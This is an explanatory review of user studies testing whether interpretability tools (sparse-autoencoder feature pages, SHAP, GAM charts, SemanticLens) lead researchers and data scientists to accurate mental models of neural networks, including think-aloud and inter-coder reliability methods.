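# User studies of whether interpretability tools match researchers' mental models of neural networks

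## What is being compared: the network, the tool's display and the user's idea of both

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not choose how the finished network arrives at its answers and mostly do not know. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. It has produced many programs that display what happens inside a trained network or let someone alter the network and watch the result.

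A researcher who opens an interpretability tool's page about some part of a language model usually has a guess about what that part does, and revises it after reading the page. User studies of these tools test whether the revised guess is accurate. This is hard to test cleanly because a guess can agree perfectly with the page and still be wrong about the network.

### Activations, features and the feature page

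When a network processes an input, each of its parts produces numbers called activations. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then holds one list of numbers per token. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) study a classifier that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. At the layer they examine, every token has a list of 768 numbers.

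Reading such a list one neuron at a time, by looking for whatever makes that neuron's value large, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Whether or not it is correct, researchers have moved from neurons to features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature is a particular mixture of neurons and ideally stands for one concept.

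A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a device for finding candidate features. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, and its only job is to rebuild each activation list from a few ingredients. In symbols, it approximates the list x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned and each f is the amount of that direction present in the current token. The SAE that Kerrigan and colleagues trained has 6,144 directions, eight times as many as there are numbers in the list, and it allows only 8 of the f's to be above zero for any one token. With so few ingredients to spend, the SAE does best if each captures something that recurs in the text. But nothing in the training mentions concepts or human understanding. Somebody has to work out afterwards whether a given feature means anything.

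The feature page in SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, shows snippets of the articles on which a feature is most active, with a coloured line under each token to mark the strength of activation. It also has a histogram of how many articles reach each level of activation, and a box in which the user can type new text to see whether the feature responds. Many tools add a short label, such as "sports statistics", written by a person or another language model, but SAEfarer leaves the naming to the user. Some tools also offer steering, in which the user raises or lowers the feature's activation and looks at how the model's output changes. Others draw circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components or features, together with the connections between them, that jointly produces some behaviour. In one much-studied circuit, two attention heads (components that move information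 between tokens) work together so that the model can pick up patterns from its prompt.

One feature from the appendix of the SAEfarer paper gives an idea of what reading such a page involves. Its six strongest examples mention the space shuttles Atlantis, Enterprise and Discovery, a shuttle's heat shield, and so on. Anyone would call it the Space Shuttle feature. Kerrigan and colleagues then changed the range and displayed examples with activations between 1.94 and 2.82, on a scale where the strongest run up towards 8. Some of these still concern spacecraft: SpaceShipOne, the Huygens probe, a probe passing Venus. One is about Star Trek fans. In another the feature responds to "shuttled" in a sentence that has to do with buying food. In yet another it responds to "enterprise" in the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise", which the paper takes to be the aircraft carrier. (The snippet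 alone does not settle that. In a Sci/Tech article it could just as well be the starship.)

A user who sees only the top six examples would expect no response to the sentence about food, and would probably expect none to the Huygens probe. She would also expect the feature to go with the Sci/Tech label, since all six come from Sci/Tech articles that the classifier labelled correctly. Yet two of the six weaker examples, SpaceShipOne and "shuttled", come from articles that the classifier correctly labelled World. She could not judge from six snippets how common such cases are. The histogram would show her how many articles lie in the weaker range, but not what is in them.

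"Space Shuttle" may still be a fair name for the feature, even if some of its weaker activations don't fit. Kerrigan and colleagues describe low activations as noisier and less important than high ones, and they found the same pattern in a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Whether the poorly fitting activations matter depends on what the user does with the name.

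### Mental models, of the network and of the tool

The idea of a mental model is older than any of these tools. *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a standard treatment from 1983 by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, describes it as the working picture that people form of a device by interacting with it, and that they use to predict and explain what the device does. The picture need not be technically accurate, but it has to work well enough. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems. They pressed the clear key several times on every type of calculator, including those that did not need clearing between problems, and some of them called the extra presses superstition. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people forget parts of them and confuse similar devices, and that people have only a limited ability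 to "run" the models in their heads.

Norman's notation distinguishes the target system, t, from the user's mental model of it, M(t), and from C(t), the accurate and consistent conceptual model that a teacher or an engineer might supply. A psychologist who studies the user produces C(M(t)), a model of the user's model. Any user study can deliver only this, and it can be wrong about the user just as the user can be wrong about the device. Norman's remedy was to consider the purpose of a mental model, which is to let its owner anticipate what the system will do. A researcher can therefore test the user's model by asking the user for predictions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use a similar criterion in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count someone as understanding a network when knowledge of its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour or achieve some other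 practical goal with it.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) applies the term to AI, where a mental model is the user's understanding of the AI system. (A "user model" is the reverse, a computer's representation of the person.) With interpretability tools, "the system" could mean either the tool or the network. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 National Research Council report, distinguished knowing how to operate an interface from knowing how the machinery behind it works. The user of a feature page needs a mental model of the tool and another of the network, and can have either one without the other.

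In the shuttle case, a user with a good mental model of the tool knows that the page displays the strongest examples by default, that a control changes the range, and that each snippet is cut from a longer article. The activation on a token depends on the text around it, including text outside the snippet, so a user who copies a snippet into the test box may get a different result from the one on the page. Someone who does not know this could decide that the feature is unreliable, and so draw a false conclusion about the network because they misunderstood the tool. The user's model of the network might be the belief that the classifier has an internal detector for the Space Shuttle and uses it to recognise science news. That belief could be wrong even if the user knows every control in SAEfarer.

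Norman (1986) argues in *Cognitive Engineering* that users never see the designer's conception of a device. They build their own from its knobs, displays, manuals and error messages, which he called the system image. A feature page is also a system image, but the engineer who lays out a calculator's display knows what is in the registers, whereas the people who build a feature page do not know how the classifier works. Their page is itself a hypothesis about it. Norman advised designers to make the system image explicit, intelligible and consistent. Following that advice can help the user's idea match the page, but it does not make the page a more accurate description of the network.

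### Three ways to end up wrong

The network, the tool's display and the user's idea of both are three separate things to compare. A user's false belief about the network does not by itself show whether the error came from the display or from the user's reading of it.

The user may have misread a correct display. The six shuttle snippets are the strongest examples, and the page labels them that way. A user who concludes that the feature responds to nothing else is inferring something the page doesn't show. Training might help, or a page that shows weaker examples by default.

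Alternatively, the display may be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what the network computes. This is a fault in the tool, whether or not anyone looks at the display. SAEs can have this fault because a feature is part of the SAE, and the classifier may not use the corresponding direction. Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory. SAEfarer's feature rankings have a related limit, which its makers acknowledge. The rankings show which features are associated with which predictions, but not whether the features influence those predictions. Steering is a more direct test. If someone turned the shuttle feature down and the classifier still labelled shuttle stories Sci/Tech with the same confidence, that would be evidence against the belief that the feature is a detector that drives the label.

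The user may also read an unfaithful display correctly and inherit its error. This is distinct from the fault in the display, since a display can be wrong without misleading the user. A sceptical user who tries a dozen sentences in the test box may see that a label is wrong and form no false belief. A user who does inherit the error will still pass any test of whether she understood the display. Suppose a tool had labelled the shuttle feature "Space Shuttle only". Asked what the feature responds to, a careful reader would answer wrongly because she had read the label correctly, so teaching her to read the page better would not help.

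Misreading is hard to separate from unfaithfulness when a display is selective, as pages of top examples always are. The best-known case is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model. The sentences that most activated its neuron 221 strongly suggested a concept related to song titles. The researchers then fed the same network 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, and the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Every example on both lists was genuine. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which automatically generates descriptions of neurons in image classifiers, reports something similar within a single dataset. Its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of activating images well, but images drawn from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts, only slightly related to the description. These were the most interpretable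 neurons in their layers, so a poor choice of neurons doesn't explain the result. The paper gives a partly innocent explanation, which is that the image collection held few pictures of each higher-level concept, so the good matches soon ran out. A text collection could likewise run short of articles on a particular subject, such as the Space Shuttle.

Such a page is a faithful answer to "which inputs activate this most strongly, in this dataset?" but not to "what does this respond to?" Researchers have to decide which question the display is supposed to answer before they can blame either the user or the tool.

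A display can also be unfaithful because somebody built the network to deceive. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that one can construct a network whose most strongly activating natural images are misleading. This is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks.

Users can make any of these errors and still be satisfied with the tool, because a user who misreads a page or inherits an error from it still has a tidy story about the feature. A satisfaction questionnaire usefully measures how people felt about using the tool, but it doesn't compare their understanding with the network. The five PhD students who tried SAEfarer gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, conventionally "good", even though some of them doubted the quality of the underlying SAEs. Users may even be more satisfied with a less informative display. For example, six snippets about the Space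 Shuttle are more pleasant to read than a mixed sample that includes food and Star Trek, though the mixed sample is more informative.

### Why auditors should care

Auditors search a model for faults or hidden behaviour, and they increasingly have internal evidence as well as the model's outputs. Barez and colleagues argue that internal evidence is most needed for finding intentions that a model does not reveal in its outputs and for verifying that a capability is absent, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. An auditor with the wrong idea is also least likely to be corrected in these cases, because the outputs look fine.

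Suppose an auditor names the nuclear-weapons feature in the SAEfarer paper from its top examples and sets an alarm to go off whenever the feature is active. The alarm would also go off for an article about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, which is among the feature's weaker examples. Somebody would soon notice these false alarms. It would be harder to notice the opposite mistake, in which the auditor looks at a feature's top examples, finds them harmless and moves on. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates something similar in a model that had learned a known bias. The examples with the highest activations did not reveal the bias, but examples from the middle of the range did. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which a real auditor would not.

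Nobody can say with any confidence how often trained researchers make mistakes like these. Sharkey and colleagues list human-computer interaction with model internals among the field's open problems, and studies of researchers using tools on the inside of a network are few and small. The participants in larger studies are mostly data scientists working with tabular data, or non-experts judging explanations of a model's output. When data scientists misread charts of input variables, that is good evidence that trained people misread charts, but it is weaker evidence about SAE features, because the user has to work out what the variable is before reading anything off it.

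## Observing data scientists as they use explanation tools

Data scientists build and check predictive models, usually from tables in which each row is a person or event and each column is an input variable. Many use explanation tools, which score how much each input variable contributed to the model's output. Data scientists far outnumber interpretability researchers, so it is easier to recruit enough of them for a study. It is also easier to agree on the correct reading of the tools' charts than on the correct name for an SAE feature.

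### Contextual inquiry, with a notebook in place of an office

In a contextual inquiry, a researcher usually visits people at their workplace, watches them do their own work, and asks them about it as they go. The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for designers, lists four principles for the method. The researcher plans the visit around a clear purpose (focus), watches real work where it happens (context), draws out things that people do without mentioning them (partnership), and works out with them which parts of the work matter (interpretation).

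Observing data scientists is a good way to learn what they do with explanation tools, but not whether they are right. An observer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset can't tell what the data scientist has missed. According to lecture notes from George Mason University, re-creating an experience like the real one can substitute for direct observation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), using a computational notebook, a document that combines runnable code with text and charts. They knew what was wrong with the data because they had planted the faults themselves.

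Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company to find out which faults would be realistic. In interviews of about 40 minutes each, the data scientists described problems they ran into when building and evaluating models. The researchers sorted the answers into six themes, then worked each theme into a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census or into a question about it. Each row of the dataset describes a person, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000.

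For the inquiry, the researchers recruited eleven participants through a company mailing list. They began each session by asking how the participant usually worked. The participant then received a printed tutorial on one tool, explored the notebook freely and filled in a questionnaire about trust in the tool. Next, the participant answered ten questions about the dataset and the model, six of them aimed at the known problems, and rated their confidence in each answer. After the participant filled in the trust questionnaire again, the researchers held a short interview about the experience and whether the tool would be useful in the participant's own work.

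### How the two tools score an input variable

Six participants used a generalized additive model, or GAM. It computes a score by adding up separate contributions:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on only one input variable. The curve for age may rise, fall and rise again, but it doesn't depend on schooling or marital status, so the software can draw it as a simple chart. Because the curves are the model, a GAM's chart cannot misrepresent what the model computes, although someone can still misread it.

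The other five used SHAP, which is designed for models too complicated to draw. SHAP takes one prediction and divides the credit for it among the input variables, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who cooperated. Roughly, a variable's share is the average change in the model's output when that variable joins a group of the others, taken over the possible groups. The shares add up:

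prediction = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The base value is the model's average output, and each share φ can be positive or negative. For a yes-or-no outcome such as high income, the software often works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A share of 0.5 is then a change of 0.5 in the log-odds, not a 50-percentage-point change in probability or half of the prediction, but the chart doesn't make this obvious.

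Both tools also rank the variables across the whole dataset. SHAP's usual ranking averages the size of each variable's shares and ignores their signs. A variable that matters a lot for a few people can have a low average. *Summarize with Caution* (2022), which tried other summaries on census data from the same source, warns against relying too much on averages, especially when checking a model for fairness.

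### What eleven people noticed

On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Ten of the eleven doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognised that explanations of 20 misclassified people would not help anyone improve the model much, but they needed little information from the charts to notice either problem.

The other four problems were in the data. Four participants noticed that something was wrong with age, and three saw that two education variables held the same information. Three questioned the arbitrary bands for hours worked, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44, even with lenient scoring. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted, as did a wish for more testing, and the question had already directed the participant to the right variable. Yet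 the participants' average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned that being 38 predicts a high income, and the age chart had a spike there. One GAM user observed that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence, did not know why, and decided that it "makes sense". This participant had read the chart correctly, and the chart showed the model correctly, but the participant mistook the spike for a fact about incomes. Comparing the user's reading, the chart and the model would reveal no error, because all three match, so someone also has to ask where the data came from.

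Another participant did check the result with a test of average ages and reported that it "says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same corrupted age data, so its agreement with SHAP was not evidence that either was right.

Some participants also trusted the tools because other people did. One supposed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that a popular tool displayed them for a reason. Two participants were more skeptical. One complained that the GAM charts came with no interpretation. The other decided that SHAP's charts make its scores easy to misread, and wanted to go back and check every earlier answer. Kaur and colleagues classify both cases as under-use of the tools, which seems unfair to the second participant.

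They conclude more broadly that most participants relied too heavily on the tools. The participants' remarks support this, but every participant had a tool, so it is unclear whether people without one would have caught more of the faults. A plain histogram of ages might have revealed the spike at 38 faster than either tool did.

### What the survey added

Observing eleven people can show that a mistake happens but not how common it is, so Kaur and colleagues also ran a survey and analysed 197 responses from people with some experience of machine learning. These participants could not explore anything themselves. Instead, they saw charts from one of the two tools, a tutorial, and the output of commands that people in the contextual inquiry had commonly run. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the names of the input variables on the charts so that the least important ones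 appeared as the most important. The four resulting groups had 46 to 51 members each.

The survey asked participants what the axes of the charts represented. Each chart has one axis for the score, with the title "Score" or "Shap value". Three of the researchers graded the descriptions of that axis:

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one input variable | Ranking for the whole dataset |
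|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

The bottom row is better evidence of misunderstanding than the top row. People in the bottom group often mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the label in the data, and either belief would lead them to wrong conclusions about the model. The standard for the top row was high, and someone who typed "Shap value" may have understood the chart well enough but been in a hurry. Kaur and colleagues say they found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper grasp of the scores.

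The charts with rearranged names tested whether people pay attention to what a chart shows. Participants who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention. GAM users were more sceptical here than SHAP users. But the groups did not differ detectably in their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. Few people in any group voiced suspicion. One participant looked at a rearranged SHAP chart and wrote that a college education, full-time private-sector work, marriage and white race indicated a high income, which "makes actual sense". Across all four groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment.

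Participants also answered four multiple-choice questions about the contents of the charts, and did equally well with real and rearranged names. This is unsurprising, because a typical question was which variable was third most important according to the explanation, and anyone can read off the third-longest bar whether or not its label is right. Such questions can detect users who misread a chart, but not users who read a false chart correctly and believe it.

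GAM users scored higher on these questions than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. The charts may not account for the whole difference, because the two tools explained different models, though the models were nearly equal in accuracy.

People who had used machine learning for longer were slightly better at reading the charts and slightly less inclined to find the explanations reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the second relationship strong, but the correlation is −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. They had preregistered their main comparisons but not these analyses. Participants' confidence in understanding the charts also rose with their accuracy in reading them, with a correlation of 0.49. This complicates the picture of over-trust, because many participants apparently had some idea of how well they were doing.

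### Experts and novices with SHAP

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which Kaur also co-authored, looked at expertise more closely by comparing 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they used SHAP.

The researchers measured expertise with a published 31-question multiple-choice test of AI literacy. They classed participants who scored 67% or more as experts and those who scored between 33% and 66% as novices. They also interviewed participants about their experience and could overrule the test. They say this happened rarely, but their list of participants suggests otherwise. Seven of the eleven novices had scored above the expert cut-off, one of them with 94%, and one of the experts had scored 45%.

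In a first round of recruitment from public forums, 400 people scored high on the test, but interviews showed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded that round. Still, the labels "expert" and "novice" depend heavily on the researchers' judgment in an interview, and the two groups were fairly similar in age and experience. Everyone was between 21 and 30 years old, and job experience averaged 23 months among the experts and about 14 among the novices.

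The notebook contained the Titanic passenger list, a model that predicted who survived, and several kinds of SHAP chart. Participants thought aloud as they explored it and could write their own code. The tutorial explained SHAP with charts from a different dataset, so nobody had seen the test charts beforehand. Participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about which variables mattered most overall or for one passenger, how a small change to a passenger's details would alter the prediction, and why the model's prediction for a passenger was wrong.

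Novices answered 80.9% of questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this more to style than ability, since novices inspected every chart and experts skimmed. They report no significance test, and the gap is less than one question in ten. With standard deviations of about 17 points and groups this small, chance could easily produce that gap, and the experts could even be the better readers. There is no sign in the scores that expertise protected people from misreading. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

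The groups behaved differently. Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model and seldom checked it by other means. One recalled a chart as showing that men on the Titanic had been more likely to survive than women, then noted that the prediction for an individual passenger fitted this pattern. Women actually survived at a much higher rate than men, and another novice read the plots as showing this. The first novice's remark may have been a slip of the tongue. If it was a misreading, the novice should have noticed the error from the chart for the individual prediction, but took that chart as confirmation.

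Experts started from their own hypotheses about the data and often ignored SHAP in favour of code they had written themselves. Their caution led several of them to a different error, blaming SHAP for oddities in its charts that came from faults in the data or the model, such as overfitting to a few unusual passengers. An expert who makes this mistake dismisses a chart that has revealed a real fault. Only two experts correctly distinguished the tool from the model it was describing.

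*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study of 20 people using SHAP and two related methods, gives some support to this difference in attitude. Novices also trusted the explanations more, and experts were more critical of how complete they were. It is less clear whether knowledge helps people read the charts. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (2026), Collaris, Liang and colleagues quizzed 546 people, mostly without a background in AI, about SHAP charts. Those who claimed more knowledge of AI did very slightly worse. This conflicts with Kaur's survey, though the measures differ. Kaur and colleagues asked how long people had used machine learning and how much of their daily work it was, whereas Collaris and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge. Naqvi and colleagues also tried a self-rating scale but dropped it because almost everybody rated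 themselves highly.

### Why practitioners do or don't take up a method

These sessions gave participants a tool to use, but at work someone first has to choose one. In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. The practitioners had different tasks but nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods.

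The difficulties had three sources. The first was formulating the problem, which roughly means turning a worry about a model into a question that a method can answer. A participant in Kaur's contextual inquiry had described the same trouble, saying that without a hypothesis "it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". The second was that investigating a model is a social process in which people depend on colleagues. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, had likewise found several distinct roles in such work when they talked to 22 practitioners. The third was the lack of standard practice between teams with different functions, which, like the other two, does not concern the accuracy of the methods.

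Ashtari and colleagues then presented early designs to seven practitioners. They concluded that self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular instruction inside the tools, however experienced they are. The sample was small and came from one company, but the conclusion fits the other evidence. If people adopt a tool because their colleagues use it, and nobody then checks what they think its scores mean, the tool can become popular while its users stay confused about it. New users are then reassured by its popularity, as some of Kaur's participants were.

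### Would interpretability researchers make the same mistakes?

None of these studies tested people on a network's internal features, whose meaning users must first work out, and none of the participants were interpretability researchers. A researcher who has trained sparse autoencoders knows where the numbers on a feature page come from and may spend weeks on one network, whereas Kaur's participants had a short session with an unfamiliar dataset and nothing at stake. The survey's 1.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many interpretability researchers understand their own displays.

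The habits behind these mistakes arguably have little to do with input variables. People accepted a chart because it looked clear, trusted a tool because it was popular, and made up reasons for whatever appeared at the top. They could do the same with a feature page. The rearranged names in Kaur's survey come closest to the problem of wrong feature labels, since in both cases real numbers are paired with false descriptions. Survey participants knew enough about incomes that they could have objected that the ranking was implausible, whereas someone reading a label on an unfamiliar feature has much less knowledge to check it against.

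Limited evidence suggests that specialists make such errors too. In *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, Collaris and his colleague Weerts describe interviews with data scientists whose expectations of importance scores did not match what the techniques compute. They add, anecdotally, that even some researchers who study explanation methods confuse two incompatible ways of computing the scores. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations.

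There is even less evidence from interpretability practitioners themselves. *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025), a one-person project, surveyed and interviewed some of them about their visualization tools, and they complained of fragmented workflows. These complaints are useful to designers, but they don't show whether the practitioners read the displays correctly.

The reply is plausible but untested, and part of it would be easy to test with a slightly modified version of Kaur's question about the axes. Researchers could ask SAEfarer users what an activation of 2.8 on the Space Shuttle feature means. A good answer would describe it as an amount of one direction in the SAE's reconstruction, not as the probability that the text is about a space shuttle or as the feature's influence on the label.

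## Think-aloud sessions with researchers using tools that open the network

The data scientists in the studies above read charts of input variables, and the experimenters could mark many of their answers right or wrong. Studies of people using tools on a network's activations rely more on what participants say. In a think-aloud session, a participant says whatever comes to mind while working on a task. The recording can show when someone misreads a display or why they drop an idea, which a questionnaire at the end would miss. But these reports are good evidence only if people can describe their own thinking accurately and if describing it doesn't change it.

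### What people can report

Psychologists distrusted verbal reports for much of the twentieth century. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report is a measurement like any other, and that using it requires a theory of how the person produced it. In their theory, people can directly report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report 315 (7 times 45) on reaching it. They can't report how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they retrieve the answer from long-term memory without any intermediate steps. People also can't report the steps of a well-practised skill, because those steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

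An interpretability researcher experienced with feature pages may look at six snippets and recognise "sports statistics" at once. The transcript will then contain the name but not how she arrived at it. If asked why she chose it, she will probably give a reason, but she may be inferring it rather than remembering it. However, Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that experts still voice a lot of planning, evaluation and reasoning, and that this thinking contributes to their better performance.

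The quality of a verbal report also depends on when people give it. Concurrent reports, which people give while they work, draw on what is in short-term memory. Retrospective reports, which people give afterwards, can still be good if the task was short and the question comes immediately, but after a long session of similar tasks people forget details and confuse one task with another. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes this worse, because participants can answer from their ideas about how people should do such tasks. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it.

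Answers to leading questions are weak evidence, because a participant who is asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. It is much more convincing when participants say, unprompted, that they are trying to get X. Likewise, a user of a feature page who mutters "let me see the weaker examples" gives the researcher better evidence than one who later agrees that she looked at them.

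### Why "keep talking" differs from "explain why"

Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels by how much extra work they require. Voicing a thought that is already in words (Level 1) should change nothing. Putting a mental image into words (Level 2) takes time but should not change the course of thought. Explaining one's reasons, or reporting only thoughts of a certain kind (Level 3), makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, so it can change what they do.

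The 1980 article reviews experiments on both thinking aloud and explaining one's reasons. In one, by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while they worked out which property distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked in silence. Those who thought aloud solved about as many problems but took around 50% longer. In another, by Gagné and Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did much better afterwards on a harder version.

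In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory on 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. A procedure is "reactive" if it changes what it measures. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. Both tended to make people slower, so comparing a think-aloud group's times with a silent group's is unfair.

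One author of the meta-analysis was testing his own theory, but the bigger limitation is that an average effect near zero can hide effects on particular tasks. Critics have reported that talking makes people worse at recognising faces and solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. Recognising the common theme in a set of snippets might resemble either of those tasks, or neither. The meta-analysis predates SAE feature pages, so it can't show which.

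*The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026) used a task somewhat closer to exploring a network. In the study, 44 university employees spent 30 minutes searching the web and taking notes on how gut bacteria affect health. A moderator said "please keep talking" whenever they fell silent for too long. When asked afterwards whether thinking aloud had affected their approach, the participants described seven kinds of harm and 14 kinds of benefit. Ten found it unnatural, eight felt that it divided their attention, and seven said it took extra time. Six said they became more aware of their thought process, and five said they became more deliberate. One of those five said that voicing the search approach "made me second guess why I was doing it that way".

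That last effect is a concern for studies of mental models, because a researcher who second-guesses her reading of a feature after hearing herself say it will look more careful in the study than she is at her desk. Still, the evidence is participants' opinions, there was no comparison group that worked silently, and participants answered the kind of general, retrospective question that Ericsson and Simon warned about.

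The evidence against asking "why" during the task is stronger. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 effect sizes from studies of learning and found that prompting people to explain the material to themselves improved learning by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.55). An experimenter who keeps asking "Why do you think this feature is about sport?" is partly teaching the participant, and may improve the mental model the study is supposed to measure.

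The 1998 article recommends telling participants to concentrate on the task and merely voice their thoughts, without explaining them to anyone. Because many people, students especially, expect to have to explain themselves, it also recommends warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. In a good warm-up, participants say things like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "let's see". The experimenter can ask about reasons after the task but should treat the answers as retrospective.

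### From a transcript to codes

To compare participants' long transcripts, researchers label passages with codes such as "states a causal hypothesis" or "misreads the axis". In Choi and Arguello's procedure, for example, one researcher read all 44 answers and drafted a codebook with a definition and sample quotations for each code. Two researchers revised it together, coded every answer separately, and measured how well they agreed before discussing their disagreements. The order matters because coders who have already talked through their differences will agree.

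Simple percentage agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, since two coders who both write "no" almost everywhere will agree most of the time whatever they read. Choi and Arguello used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It was above 0.8 for ten of their 21 codes, between 0.6 and 0.8 for another ten, and lower for one. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and is more flexible. It works with any number of coders and with gaps in the data. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

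α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the coders actually had and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if their labels had nothing to do with the passages. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

In Krippendorff's simplest example, two coders called Meg and Owen mark ten items with 0 or 1. The items could be passages from a transcript, with 1 meaning that the participant makes a causal claim. Meg and Owen agree on six items and disagree on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Between them they wrote 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. The chance that two of those twenty labels drawn at random would differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

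*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) summarises Krippendorff's guidance on interpreting alpha. A value of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. The value also depends on how disagreement is counted. For ordered ratings, such as confidence from 1 to 5, alpha can count small disagreements less than large ones. In one of Krippendorff's examples, the same labels from four coders give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered categories and 0.815 when treated as ranks.

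In very small studies, alpha can be very low even when coders mostly agree. Suppose two coders judge whether each of eight participants used a certain strategy. One says all eight did, and the other says seven did. They agree on seven of the eight participants, but alpha is zero because two labels drawn at random from their fifteen "yes" labels and one "no" would differ as often as the coders did. In a study of this size, coding many short passages is better than giving each participant a single label.

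A high alpha means that the coders apply the codebook in the same way, but they can still both be wrong that a participant "understands the feature."

### Eight researchers debug an image model

The most informative study of people working with a network's internal features is *From Attribution to Action*, by Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026). They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who used a web tool called SemanticLens to investigate CLIP. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and it can classify an image by choosing the label that matches best. Participants' experience with explanation methods ranged from none to extensive, and only one had used steering before.

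SemanticLens uses an SAE to split CLIP's representation of an image into features. For each feature it displays a short description, example images that activate it strongly, its activation a on the current image, and an attribution score

R = a × ∂y/∂a

where y is the model's output for a given label. The second factor is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. The score therefore estimates how much the feature contributes to the prediction, but it is only an estimate. To test it, the user moves a slider m between −1 and 1 and runs the model again with the activation

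a′ = a(1 + m)

At −1 the feature is off, at 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the activation doubles.

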